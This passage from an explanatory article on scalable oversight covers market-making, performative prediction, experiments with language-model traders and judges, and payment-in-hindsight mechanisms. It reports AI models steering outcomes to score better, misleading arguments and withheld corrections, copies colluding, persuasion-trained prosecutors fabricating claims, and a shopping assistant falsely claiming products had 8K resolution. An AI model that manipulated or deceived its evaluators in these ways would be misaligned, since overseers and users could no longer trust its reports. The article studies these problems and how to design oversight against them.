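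M's predictions can also influence the opinion they are supposed to predict, which researchers call performative prediction. Hubinger's proposal makes this more likely by letting Adv quote M, because H then learns some of M's answers before reaching a conclusion.

M's training formula is a strictly proper scoring rule. If a prediction has no effect on the outcome, such a rule gives the best expected score only to a forecaster who reports its true beliefs. But Hudson explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) that these rules also give higher expected scores when outcomes are easier to predict. A forecaster who can influence the outcome therefore has an incentive to make it more extreme.

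Suppose the arguments alone would leave H at 0.60, but H also sees M's prediction and settles halfway between the two. If M predicts 0.60, H ends up at 0.60 and M's loss is 0.67. M gets its lowest possible loss, 0.64, by predicting 0.82, which moves H to 0.71. The prediction that minimizes M's loss therefore differs from both the 0.60 H would have reached without seeing it and the 0.71 H ends up at.

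In a more serious example from Hudson, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. The table shows the predictor's average loss for several predictions, calculated with the same formula as M's.

| Predicted chance of death | Extra care | Actual chance of death | Average loss |
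|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 1.47 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.44 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 1.06 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 1.86 |

No prediction comes true, because each one leads to an outcome that contradicts it. A predictor that learns only from past outcomes would therefore keep moving back and forth across the threshold. One that found the prediction with the lowest loss would choose exactly 70%, the highest prediction that doesn't trigger the care that would save most of these patients.

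Ordinary training does not directly teach a model to exploit its influence, because the training adjusts predictions to fit outcomes and ignores how the predictions affect those outcomes. But Hudson describes several ways a model could still learn to do so. It might search for the prediction with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever of several models scored best. A model trained only on historical data might also keep its habits in a setting where its predictions affect outcomes. The scoring formula is a flawed target, but whether M would learn to exploit it depends on training.

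Hubinger wants M to ignore its own influence, like a counterfactual oracle, which reports what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. In the example where H settles halfway, such an M would predict 0.60, and H would end up at 0.60. Developers could not achieve this just by hiding M's answers from H, because the solution to the summing problem relies on H seeing them.

Hudson proposes a different remedy, in which the decision maker asks at least two predictors what would happen under every available action. A single predictor could answer dishonestly to steer the decision maker towards an action whose outcome is easier to predict. The hospital's predictor, for example, could claim that extra care would raise the chance of death above 90%, so that the doctors withhold it and the 90% prediction for patients without care comes true. Hudson instead scores each predictor on its own accuracy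 minus the average accuracy of the others. A predictor then gains nothing by making the outcome easier to predict, because this helps its rivals just as much. Hudson proves that, under this scoring, honest predictions are an equilibrium and the decision maker chooses the best action in every equilibrium.

In an artificial test with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without this competition became less accurate overall as they learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable actions. Models trained with it became more accurate, and the decision maker got better results. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. One version, which compared two slightly different predictions from the same model, removed it faster than training in which predictions could not affect the outcome.

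For market-making, developers could train two copies of M and reward each for predicting H's conclusion better than the other. Neither copy would then gain by making H more certain. But Hudson's proof assumes that the predictors have the same information and make a separate prediction for each action. H forms an opinion instead of choosing from a list of actions, so each copy would probably have to predict what H would conclude from each possible set of arguments. Competition also would not correct H's errors, because a copy would still do better by predicting them.

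## Market-making tried with language models

Shah and Hubinger wanted experiments to test whether market-making's predictions would settle on the truth. In the published attempts so far, language models have played the roles without being trained for them.

Holmes (2024) made the first attempt at market-making with language models in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a notebook written for a course on AI alignment. It shows that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can act as the predictor and adversary. The notebook does not train these models, and Holmes says it does not evaluate whether the scheme works.

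### One model in both roles

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran the whole loop on questions with known answers, using the same model as predictor and trader. The predictor reads a yes-or-no question and writes a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader reads this judgement and writes one sentence to raise or lower the probability as much as possible. It is told not to make anything up. The predictor then judges the question again after reading the trader's arguments. In one prompt, the question is whether it was wrong to wash the dishes with dishwashing liquid. The predictor's judgement is that this was certainly acceptable, and the trader has to write a sentence that changes that judgement.

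The loop ends after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of one another. This is a loose test of whether the prediction has settled, because a predictor that moves from 0.42 to 0.50 to 0.60 passes even though its answer has changed from no to yes and its probability may still be rising.

The researchers then compared the accuracy of the predictor's first and last judgements. They used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, CommonsenseQA 2.0, which tests everyday knowledge, and Scruples, a set of real dilemmas from online advice forums. They also used two parts of the ETHICS dataset, one on everyday moral judgement and one on justice. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

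| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS Commonsense | ETHICS Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

(For the GPT models on ETHICS Justice, the paper prints −1.0, which is the average without GPT-4.1 nano.)

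The Qwen models improved in almost all of their 35 results and got worse in only two. The other two families got worse in 20 of 45. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight models, lost accuracy in eight of their ten results. Llama's gain on TruthfulQA comes mostly from its largest model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three improved by an average of one point.

### What the gains measure

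The predictor in *AI safety via market making* forecasts a human evaluator's conclusion, but this experiment had no evaluator at all. The predictor gave its own opinion, and the researchers checked it against the dataset's answers. The results therefore measure whether a model answers better after a copy of itself has argued with it. They don't show whether a person would come to believe the truth, or whether a model could learn to predict that person's beliefs.

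The trader also received no reward for moving the prediction. It was only instructed to do so, and nothing in the experiment could teach it that lying or withholding information works. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed both models would act in good faith. They also suggest that the framework allows for myopic agents that are blind to past information, but Hubinger requires a different kind of myopia. A trader that forgets its earlier arguments could still choose its next one for the sake of later rewards. The experiment did not check for this kind of planning, and the trader was unlikely to develop it without training.

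Even as a way of improving a model's answers, the method needs a fairer comparison. The predictor gets up to ten attempts, but its score is compared with the score from a single attempt. Some of the improvement might come from thinking about the question again, whatever the trader wrote. The researchers could have tested this by asking the predictor to reconsider without giving it an argument.

Reconsidering doesn't always help, though. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 76.4% to 67.2% after it revised its own answers for three rounds. A vote among independent answers is a harder baseline to beat. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares such a vote with discussions in which five copies of a model read one another's answers and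 revised their own. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, but it has no judge and no copy has to defend a side. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| Model | One answer | Best form of discussion | Vote among five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Discussion improved on a single answer, but voting without discussion did better still. Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how agents update their beliefs. Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of three and the wrong answer a weight of two, so it believes the right one with probability 0.60. It then reads an answer from a copy with the same beliefs and adds one to that answer's weight. The copy is right with probability 0.60, in which case the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 4/6. Otherwise it falls to 3/6.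 The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.60, the same as before. Discussion can raise this average only if agents give more weight to right answers than to wrong ones.

*When Debate Helps* (2026) looks for possible gains on questions where at least one member of a group proposes the right answer but most vote for a wrong one. A trader might help with such questions by pointing out what the predictor missed. But the predictor would also have to distinguish good arguments from bad ones, or the trader could move it away from right answers just as easily. Comparing this method with voting, using the same amount of compute, would show whether the trader's arguments help.

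### Claims about scale and debate

Gho and colleagues report that medium-sized models benefit most. They suggest that very small models cannot make good use of the arguments, while the largest are either already accurate or too confident in their first answers. The Qwen models mostly fit this pattern. Averaged over the five datasets, the gain rises from zero for the smallest model to 14.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter one, then falls to 4.0 for the 32-billion one, but rises again to 6.5 for the largest. The largest model gained most in the Llama family, and the smallest gained most among the three GPT-4.1 models.

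A model that starts out more accurate would gain less from the trader's arguments, even if it handled them in the same way. Suppose, as an invented example, that the arguments correct 30% of a model's wrong answers and spoil 5% of its right ones. A model that begins at 50% accuracy gains 12.5 percentage points. One that begins at 80% gains two, and one that begins at 90% loses 1.5, because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. A method that helps weak models could therefore make strong ones worse.

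This experiment could not test what happens when models become more capable than their evaluator, which is the more important question for scalable oversight. The predictor and the trader were always equally capable, so a larger predictor faced a more capable trader but was also better at judging what the trader wrote.

The paper also reports that market-making was up to eight percentage points more accurate than debate, but gives neither the results nor the rules of the debates. According to its conclusion, debate sometimes produced the larger improvement over its own baseline. If market-making still finished level or ahead in those cases, it must have started from a higher baseline. The difference could then come from how the researchers prompted the models for their first answers.

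A later paper by Begin and colleagues, with seven of the same authors, had more mixed results. It compared multi-agent debate with a prediction market in which ten copies of a model bet on two possible answers. With nine honest agents and one told to work against the truth, debate was right 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%. With one honest agent and nine adversaries, debate fell to 44.0%, worse than guessing, and the market to 59.6%. The market may therefore be harder for a dishonest majority to sway. But a market of ten traders is different from Hubinger's pair of models, so these results don't show which of the two proposals is better.

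### Measuring whether honesty pays

A method for scalable oversight should make honesty the better strategy for the model it oversees. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring this directly. They run the method on each question twice, once with an agent that argues for the true answer and once with an agent that argues for the false one. The agent score difference is

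log(judge's belief in the true answer when the agent argues for it) − log(judge's belief in the false answer when the agent argues for it)

In their example, the judge ends up 80% sure of the true answer after hearing the truthful agent, and 60% sure of the false answer after hearing the liar. The difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29, so honesty is rewarded slightly more. The two probabilities don't have to add up to one because they come from separate runs. If the judge instead ended up 60% sure of the true answer and 80% sure of the false one, the difference would be −0.29, and training on these scores would favour lying.

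The judge's accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a judge believes whatever the agent says. In one of the researchers' trials, the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose to argue for the right answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right equally often. But the agent would score the same for lying as for telling the truth, so the agent score difference would be zero. The judge's accuracy would come entirely from the agent's existing tendency to be honest, and would disappear with a deceptive agent.

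The significance of an accuracy result also depends on the baseline. Earlier experiments often compared debate with a single adviser who had to defend a randomly chosen answer. A judge who hears both sides should do better than one who, half the time, hears only the wrong side, so beating this baseline is weak evidence that debate is the best method available.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure on 100 school mathematics problems. The judge was a small model, GPT-4o mini, and the agents were more capable models, some with a calculator. For this test, the researchers replaced the logarithms with twice the difference between the judge's two beliefs, so the best possible score is 2.

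| What the judge hears | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| A debate between two agents (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Nothing | 1.24 |
| One argument from one agent | 1.23 |
| One agent whom the judge can question (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate gave agents the strongest incentive to be honest, but most of that incentive was present even when the judge heard nothing from them, so the judge could probably solve many of these problems alone. Being able to question a single agent made the judge much easier to mislead. More persuasive debaters also had more to gain from honesty, which is encouraging for debate between more capable models. But the experiment used only 100 easy problems and one judge, so the result may not hold for tasks the judge cannot do. The agents were also told to tell the truth or lie, and a model with its own reasons for lying might lie differently.

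The researchers list market-making among the methods others have proposed, but they did not test it. The predictor would be the natural model to test, since it is the one people would keep. Suppose the evaluator ends up giving the true answer a probability of 0.80. Under Hubinger's formula, a predictor that gave that answer 0.90 has a loss of 0.54, and one that gave it 0.10 has a loss of 1.86, so the predictor does better by favouring the true answer. If the evaluator ended up at 0.40 instead, those losses would be 1.42 and 0.98, and the predictor would do better by favouring the false answer.

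The adversary's reward would be a poor guide to whether the scheme works. If the prediction already gives the true answer a probability of 0.90, a further argument for the truth can earn the adversary at most 0.10, while a misleading one can earn up to 0.90. This is acceptable in Hubinger's scheme as long as the adversary can later earn reward by exposing the misleading argument. A useful test would therefore run the loop to its end, with an evaluator less capable than the models and an adversary that tries to make it settle on a false answer, and check whether the evaluator still favours the truth. Average results may still not be enough, because lying could do serious harm even if it were rewarded on only a few questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at a method's worst scores too.

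### Prediction markets with language-model traders

Other researchers have had language models trade in actual prediction markets. These experiments test some of the ideas behind Hubinger's analogy with markets, but not his scheme itself.

One of these ideas is that a settled price reflects what all the traders know. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested this in 4,076 markets with three traders each. Each trader received private information, and the three together always had enough to answer the question with certainty. In the easier markets, the typical final price gave the correct answer a probability close to one. That probability fell to 0.73 in a harder version and to chance level, 0.50, in the hardest.

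In the hardest version, a share pays out if exactly two of three yes-or-no facts are yes. The first trader knows all but the first fact, the second all but the second, and the third all but the third. All three facts are yes, so the share is worthless.

1. The first trader sees two yeses. The share pays out only if the unseen fact is a no, so the trader sets the price at 0.50. This also tells the others that the second and third facts are not both no.
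2. The second trader also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.50.
3. The third trader sees two yeses too, but can work out the missing fact. If it were a no, the second trader would have known from the first price that the second fact was a yes, and would have raised the price to 1. The missing fact must therefore be a yes, and the price should fall to 0.

Models released by April 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better than earlier ones in the three easier versions but not in this one. They were less often confidently wrong and more often left the price near 0.50. A price can therefore settle while the traders still have information that would change it, because none of them has worked out what the others' trades imply. Hubinger's adversary puts its arguments into words, so his predictor has less to infer. But letting the traders post comments made no detectable difference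 in these markets, and they usually didn't share all their reasoning.

Galanis also told some traders to maximise their profit in the current round and others to maximise it over all rounds. This made no detectable difference to the final prices. Economic theory predicts the same for fully rational traders in these markets, but these traders showed little sign of planning. They revealed more in the third and sixth rounds even when the market would run for nine, as if they expected it to end sooner. The result therefore offers little reassurance about an adversary trained to plan ahead.

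Betting can also show how confident a model is. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models predict whether six others would solve mathematics and logic problems. In some runs, the three predictors also bet imaginary coins on their answers. Predictions backed by at least 40,000 coins were right in 168 of 170 cases, while those backed by at most 1,000 were right 74% of the time. Overall accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be chance. Both figures are below the 86% accuracy of always predicting that the two weakest models, which were much weaker than the rest, would fail and the other four would succeed.

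Markets also work best when traders make different mistakes. Begin and colleagues measured how far this holds for ten copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering questions from TruthfulQA. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 1 would mean that they always fail on the same questions and 0 that their failures are unrelated. With N traders and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is roughly

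N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

For ten traders this gives 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more copies hardly helps, since the number can never exceed 1/0.70, also about 1.4. Markets with 5 to 40 traders were right 66.0% to 69.6% of the time, about the same as a single copy at 70.2%.

The researchers traced much of this similarity to preference training, which, like RLHF, relies on choices between answers. They compared versions of Tulu 3, an openly published family of models, before and after this training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%, so preference training can improve each trader but make a crowd of them less useful. The correlation was lower, at 0.40, across four model families, which makes ten traders equivalent to about 2.2 independent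 ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

Shared errors are a problem for assistants in recursive reward modelling, and they could also be one for market-making if developers build the predictor and the adversary from the same model, as Gho and colleagues did. If the two share a misconception, the adversary may never produce the argument against it, and the prediction will settle on the wrong answer. Training the adversary to find what the predictor has missed might help, as might starting from two different models, but no one has tried either remedy in a trained version of the scheme.

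## Paying for information that survives later scrutiny

Market-making rewards the adversary for any argument that moves the prediction, including a misleading one, and relies on later arguments to correct the error. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) proposes that the evaluator wait until all the information has arrived, then pay for each piece according to how much it improved their decision, given everything they have learned since. The scheme extends market-making from yes-or-no forecasts to any decision.

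### A persuasive fact and its correction

Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 10% chance of failing within a year, and an AI model has found two relevant facts. The company has missed a payment to a supplier, which on its own would raise the investor's estimate to 40%. But the company withheld the money because the goods were defective, which brings the estimate down to 20%. (The probabilities are from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, but the company is invented.)

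The investor values information by how much it improves the expected log score of the forecast, a score that is higher the more probability the forecast gave to what actually happens. If the forecast moves from p to q, and the investor's best estimate when valuing the change is r, the improvement is

r × log(q / p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

An investor who pays on receipt uses the estimate they have just formed, so r equals q. News of the missed payment alone is then worth 0.31, while both facts together are worth 0.04. A model that can make only one delivery therefore earns seven times as much by hiding the correction. If it could make two deliveries, it would earn even more by selling news of the missed payment for 0.31 and then the correction for 0.09. Such piecemeal disclosure led Christiano to give up on Grace's scheme.

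The example assumes that the investor takes the missed payment at face value. An investor who knew that the model had also looked into the reason could infer from its silence that there was probably a good excuse. With these probabilities, a missed payment without one would mean a 50% chance of failure, and reporting that would earn the model 0.51. But people often won't know what a more capable model has looked into.

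Models rewarded for immediate changes in a judge's belief do learn to mislead. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small language models act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, with another model as the juror. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's belief in a conviction rose over three speeches, and nobody spoke for the defence. Against a sceptical juror whose belief started at 10%, the prosecutors went from about one invented claim per case to more than six after 100 training steps. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not favour them over fabrication.

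Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, rewarded a persuader after every turn for making a simulated listener feel better understood, more persuaded and more open to the proposal. The persuader won full agreement in 52.5% of scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version without these rewards. Rewarding the listener's immediate reaction can therefore train persuasion effectively, but the reward for each turn does not depend on whether the persuader's claims are true.

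### Paying at the end

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call their alternative the marginal value mechanism. It works like this:

1. Developers run several copies of the model they are training, all with the same information. The first copy sends the evaluator a message.
2. The evaluator notes what they would decide if they had to choose now.
3. Further copies add messages in turn, and the evaluator notes a decision after each one. This ends when a copy expects to earn more by saying nothing.
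4. The evaluator, who has now read everything, estimates how good each of the noted decisions was. Each copy's reward is the value of the decision after its message, minus the value of the decision before it, minus a price for the message.

The price discourages the model from providing all its information. Ignoring prices, the investor now values both changes using the final estimate of 20%.

| Message | Forecast before and after | Paid on receipt | Paid at the end |
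|---|---|---|---|
| The company missed a payment | 0.10, 0.40 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| The goods were defective | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A copy that reports only the missed payment loses 0.05 once another copy supplies the correction. If it reports both facts itself, it earns 0.04.

The same method works for decisions that are not forecasts. Suppose a town plans to repair a bridge. One copy reports cracks, so the town would now replace the bridge. Another then shows that the cracks are only in the paint, so the town returns to its original plan. If the town finally judges that repair is worth 8 and replacement 5, the copy that reported the cracks loses 3 and the copy that corrected it earns 3. A further message that made the town more confident but didn't change its decision would earn nothing.

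For a yes-or-no forecast, a copy's reward is how much its message reduces the forecast's loss under Hubinger's formula. In the painting example, the adversary received a reward of 0.40 for the argument about the pigment. If the curator's own estimates had moved in the same way, the marginal value mechanism would have given the copy making this argument a reward of −0.74, because the argument moved the estimate further from the curator's final opinion.

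Revealing information in pieces no longer raises the total payment, because the rewards add up to the improvement from the first decision to the last, minus the prices. The alternating facts that could earn Hubinger's adversary 1.60 would earn the copies nothing in total, because the prediction ends where it began.

The last message is a weak point because nobody has replied to it, so the evaluator in effect pays for it on receipt. A fixed number of copies could also gain by colluding. If none of them reports the defective goods, they earn 0.31 between them instead of 0.04. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore leave the number of copies open, so that another can always join and earn 0.09 for the correction. But this works only if the new copy maximises its own reward and not the combined one. Copies of the same model might maximise the total, so the scheme seems to need something like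 the myopia that Hubinger requires of his adversary.

### A first message that nobody can profitably extend

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also derive the equilibrium, in which each copy anticipates the others' replies and maximises its own reward. The first copy sends a message that no later copy can gain by extending, and the later copies send nothing. If several messages qualify, the first copy chooses the one that the evaluator would value most after reading it.

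A message can meet the condition even if a reply to it looks profitable, as long as another copy could answer that reply and make it unprofitable. Reporting only the missed payment does not meet the condition, because another copy could earn 0.09 by adding the explanation. The first copy therefore reports both facts. The others have nothing to add, because the first copy has the same information and can include anything that would have earned them a reward.

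This resembles Hubinger's stable price, which no further argument would move. Both results depend on replies that nobody makes. But with the marginal value mechanism, developers would keep the model that supplies the information, rather than a predictor, and people would read that model's message and make the decision themselves.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator reasons perfectly from whatever they have read. A person who found a false argument more convincing than any correction would still reward that argument, as they would in market-making. The theorem also describes the equilibrium but does not show that training would reach it.

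### The cost of defending a true claim

The first message at equilibrium is not always the best one the model could send. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with a choice between two options, which we can picture as an old and a new medical treatment. A clinic prefers the old treatment, but the new one is better. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. One copy of the model could cite a trial that favours the new treatment. Another could reply, at little cost, with a second trial that favours the old one. A third could show that the second trial was flawed, but only through an analysis that costs 100.

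| Messages sent | Clinic's choice | Reward for claim | Reward for rebuttal | Reward for defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | New | 1 | – | – |
| Claim and rebuttal | Old | −1 | 1 | – |
| Claim, rebuttal and defence | New | 1 | −1 | −99 |

No copy will pay 100 to defend the claim, so the rebuttal would succeed and the first copy would lose 1 for making the claim. The first copy predicts this and does not make it. The clinic keeps the old treatment, although the first trial alone would have led it to the right choice at almost no cost. Nobody sends the misleading rebuttal either, so the clinic has no sign that information is missing.

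Costs can also leave a misleading message uncorrected. If explaining the missed payment cost 0.10, no copy would explain it for a reward of 0.09. The first copy could then report only the missed payment and keep its 0.31.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on how bad the result can be. Judged with everything the model knows, the value of the message it sends should fall short of that of the best possible message by no more than some measure of the cost of defending the right information. They have not proved this or chosen the measure. Such a limit would be of little use in the clinic's case, because the wrong choice loses only 1 and the defence costs 100. It would be more useful for important decisions where true claims cost little to defend.

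They also suggest comparing scalable oversight methods by this shortfall, which would show how much useful information an evaluator still misses. The agent score difference from Pallavi Sudhir's earlier work instead shows whether an agent scores higher by being honest than by lying.

### Messages that influence their own reward

Evaluators decide what a message was worth after reading it, so a message that permanently misleads them raises its own reward. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that advice should influence the decision but not the verdict that determines the adviser's pay. Della Penna proves that if an adviser's report can shift the probabilities of the possible verdicts by at most ε, and the verdict can change the payment by at most L, the advantage of honest advice shrinks by up to 2Lε. With payments between zero and one dollar, a shift of three percentage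 points could eliminate an advantage of six cents.

One way to prevent this is to judge each adviser using only what the others reported, but that could discourage corrections. An investor who had not read about the defective goods would still put the chance of failure at 40%, and would charge about 0.10 to the copy that lowered the forecast to 20%. That copy would profit from its correction only if another copy independently reported the same fact.

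Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecaster as the judge. Forecasters arrive one at a time and see all earlier forecasts, and the market has a fixed chance of closing after each one. Most forecasters earn the amount by which they improved on the previous forecast, measured against the final forecast. The last few receive a flat fee, so nobody profits from misleading a judge who comes right after them.

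Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, but they assume that each forecaster has private information that is independent of the others' once the truth is fixed. Copies of a model with identical information do not fit this assumption. The two facts about the company do not fit it either, because the correction matters mainly as a reply to the missed payment. On its own, the correction would lower the investor's estimate only from 10% to about 8.5%.

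### Buying information that already exists

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a separate mechanism, the recursive inspection protocol, for buying information that sellers already have. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they see it, but once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) addresses this problem by having a language model inspect the information for the buyer and forget anything it decides not to buy.

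A misleading offer can still fool the buyer's model. An earlier LessWrong post, *Reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback*, describes an advertisement claiming that only five in 1,000 appliances were faulty in a test. Another seller might know that the industry average is one in 1,000. Under recursive inspection, the model can return to the market for help judging an offer, then for help judging that help, up to a fixed depth.

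The buyer also keeps all the information the model bought along the way. Suppose a buyer choosing between rice and legumes learns that rice is unhealthy and raw legumes are toxic. While deciding whether to buy these facts, the model also learned that boiling removes the toxins. If the model discarded this information after the purchase, the buyer would choose rice. Keeping it lets the buyer choose legumes and boil them.

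Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a perfectly rational buyer who hasn't yet seen any offers expects to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other in which buyers pay for the information that helps them decide. They have built a working server for it, but they consider the protocol unsuitable for training AI models, which have to use resources to generate information instead of looking it up.

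### Letting the evidence settle the question

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a prediction market for questions that no future event will settle, such as which of several language models is best at a task. Traders can bet on the answer, submit evidence, or do both. In this example, a piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, which supports every model that gets the question right. Once traders have submitted a set number of pieces, the market picks a winner at random, with better-supported models more likely to be chosen.

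The random draw limits what traders can gain by holding evidence back. Suppose a trader has 50 questions to submit, and the market closes after 1,000 questions, of which one model answers 70% correctly and the other 50%. A setting called the temperature determines how strongly the draw favours the better model.

| Temperature | Better model's chance of winning | Limit on how far withholding can shift it |
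|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 25 percentage points |
| 1 | 55% | 2.5 percentage points |

At the higher temperature, withholding evidence achieves little, but the result is close to a coin toss. Hossain and colleagues point out that whoever set up the market can ignore the draw and count the evidence instead, provided traders have submitted all of it.

Traders earn money for good evidence even if they leave the odds unchanged. This payment is highest when the market is uncertain. With two possible answers, a trader earns about three and a half times as much for the same evidence when an answer's market probability is 50% as when it is 95%. If the market strongly favors a wrong answer, a trader therefore earns little for the evidence against it, but can also bet against that answer.

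A language model decides whether to admit each piece of evidence. Traders can challenge a ruling by staking money and submitting a counter-argument, and the same model then rules again. A challenger who fails loses the stake. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that everything still depends on this one model.

Once the judge has admitted the evidence, every piece counts equally. This makes sense for test questions, where many similar items add up, but it would work badly for the investor, because the missed payment and its explanation would cancel out. An evaluator under the marginal value mechanism can instead decide how much the first fact still matters given the second. Evidence markets are so far only a theoretical design.

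### Training with hindsight

Nobody has published results from a model trained with the marginal value mechanism. Pallavi Sudhir's personal website lists "Reinforcement Learning from Recursive Information Market Feedback" as current work.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment that did train models. They trained shopping assistants on ratings from a simulated customer, who rated the advice either immediately or after learning how the purchase had turned out. With immediate ratings, the customer's satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit of the advice fell below zero. In one case, the assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. The assistant trained on later ratings said that none of the products had it. Training on later ratings also made the advice beneficial overall.

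This supports paying for advice in hindsight, but the later information came from a simulation of the outcome. Under the marginal value mechanism, it has to come from another copy of the model, which must notice that something is wrong. That could be difficult, since Wei and colleagues found that their prosecutors became worse at recognising the same set of fabrications as training went on. Extra training made them almost perfect at recognising these but barely reduced their use of dishonest methods. However, the prosecutors had no incentive to expose a fabrication, which the marginal value mechanism would provide.

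## How hard a problem each scheme could solve in theory

Some researchers have used complexity theory to estimate how far recursive reward modelling and market-making could extend a person's judgement. Complexity theory is the study of how the work needed to answer a question grows with the question's length.

### Four classes of problem

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Exponential time grows much faster. For a question of length 100, the cube is a million, while 2^100 is about 10^30. The first three rows below use a map of towns joined by one-way roads as their example.

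| Class | Yes-or-no questions in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can answer them in polynomial time | Can someone drive from town A to town B? |
| NP | If the answer is yes, there is a solution that a computer can check in polynomial time | Is there a round trip that visits every town exactly once? |
| PSPACE | A computer can answer them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Two players take turns driving one car to a town it has not visited, and a player who cannot move loses. Can the first player force a win? |
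| EXP | A computer can answer them in exponential time | Will a certain program stop within N steps, where N is written in ordinary digits? |

Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P, but they have not proved where between the two the increase occurs.

The original debate proposal used these classes to analyse what a weak judge could achieve with strong models. Suppose the evaluator, H, can answer any question in P and nothing harder. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) defines a scheme as reaching a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a polynomial-time strategy that makes any model at optimum answer correctly. The model can use unlimited computing power. H doesn't have to be able to verify the model's answers, and can trust them only if the model really is at optimum.

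### "There is" and "for every"

Leike and colleagues compare plain reward modelling to the statement "there is an x that passes", or ∃x φ(x). The agent proposes x, and H applies the test φ. In the round-trip example, the agent draws a route and H confirms that it visits every town once. If H's test takes polynomial time, plain reward modelling covers the problems in NP.

An assistant adds a "for every", which gives ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). In a small example, two players start with five matches and take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last match wins. Agent A2 proposes the first move, x. Agent A1 looks for a reply, y, that refutes the proposal. H checks whether one or two matches remain, since the first player can then take them all and win.

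| First move | Opponent takes one | Opponent takes two |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | 3 left, fails | 2 left, passes |
| Take two | 2 left, passes | 1 left, passes |

If A2 proposes taking one match, A1 refutes this by also taking one. A1 can't refute taking two, so an optimal A2 proposes that. H has to check only one line of play, even in a game with 30 moves and two options for each, which has about a billion lines of play.

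Each extra level of assistants adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of levels can grow with the length of the question, the scheme can solve any problem in PSPACE. The driving game has this alternating form, because the first player can force a win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on.

Leike and colleagues drew two conclusions from the analogy. First, most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some solutions are easier to check than to find. This supports the assumption that evaluating work is often easier than producing it. Second, mathematicians can write almost every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternations, which suggests that chains of assistants could cover a very wide range of tasks.

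The second conclusion stretches the analogy. A statement about all whole numbers can be short and still cover infinitely many cases, some of them too large for H to check. NP also guarantees short proofs only for yes answers. A round trip proves that the answer is yes, but nobody knows a way to give a short proof for every map that lacks one. H has the same difficulty when a critic reports no faults.

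### Hubinger's results

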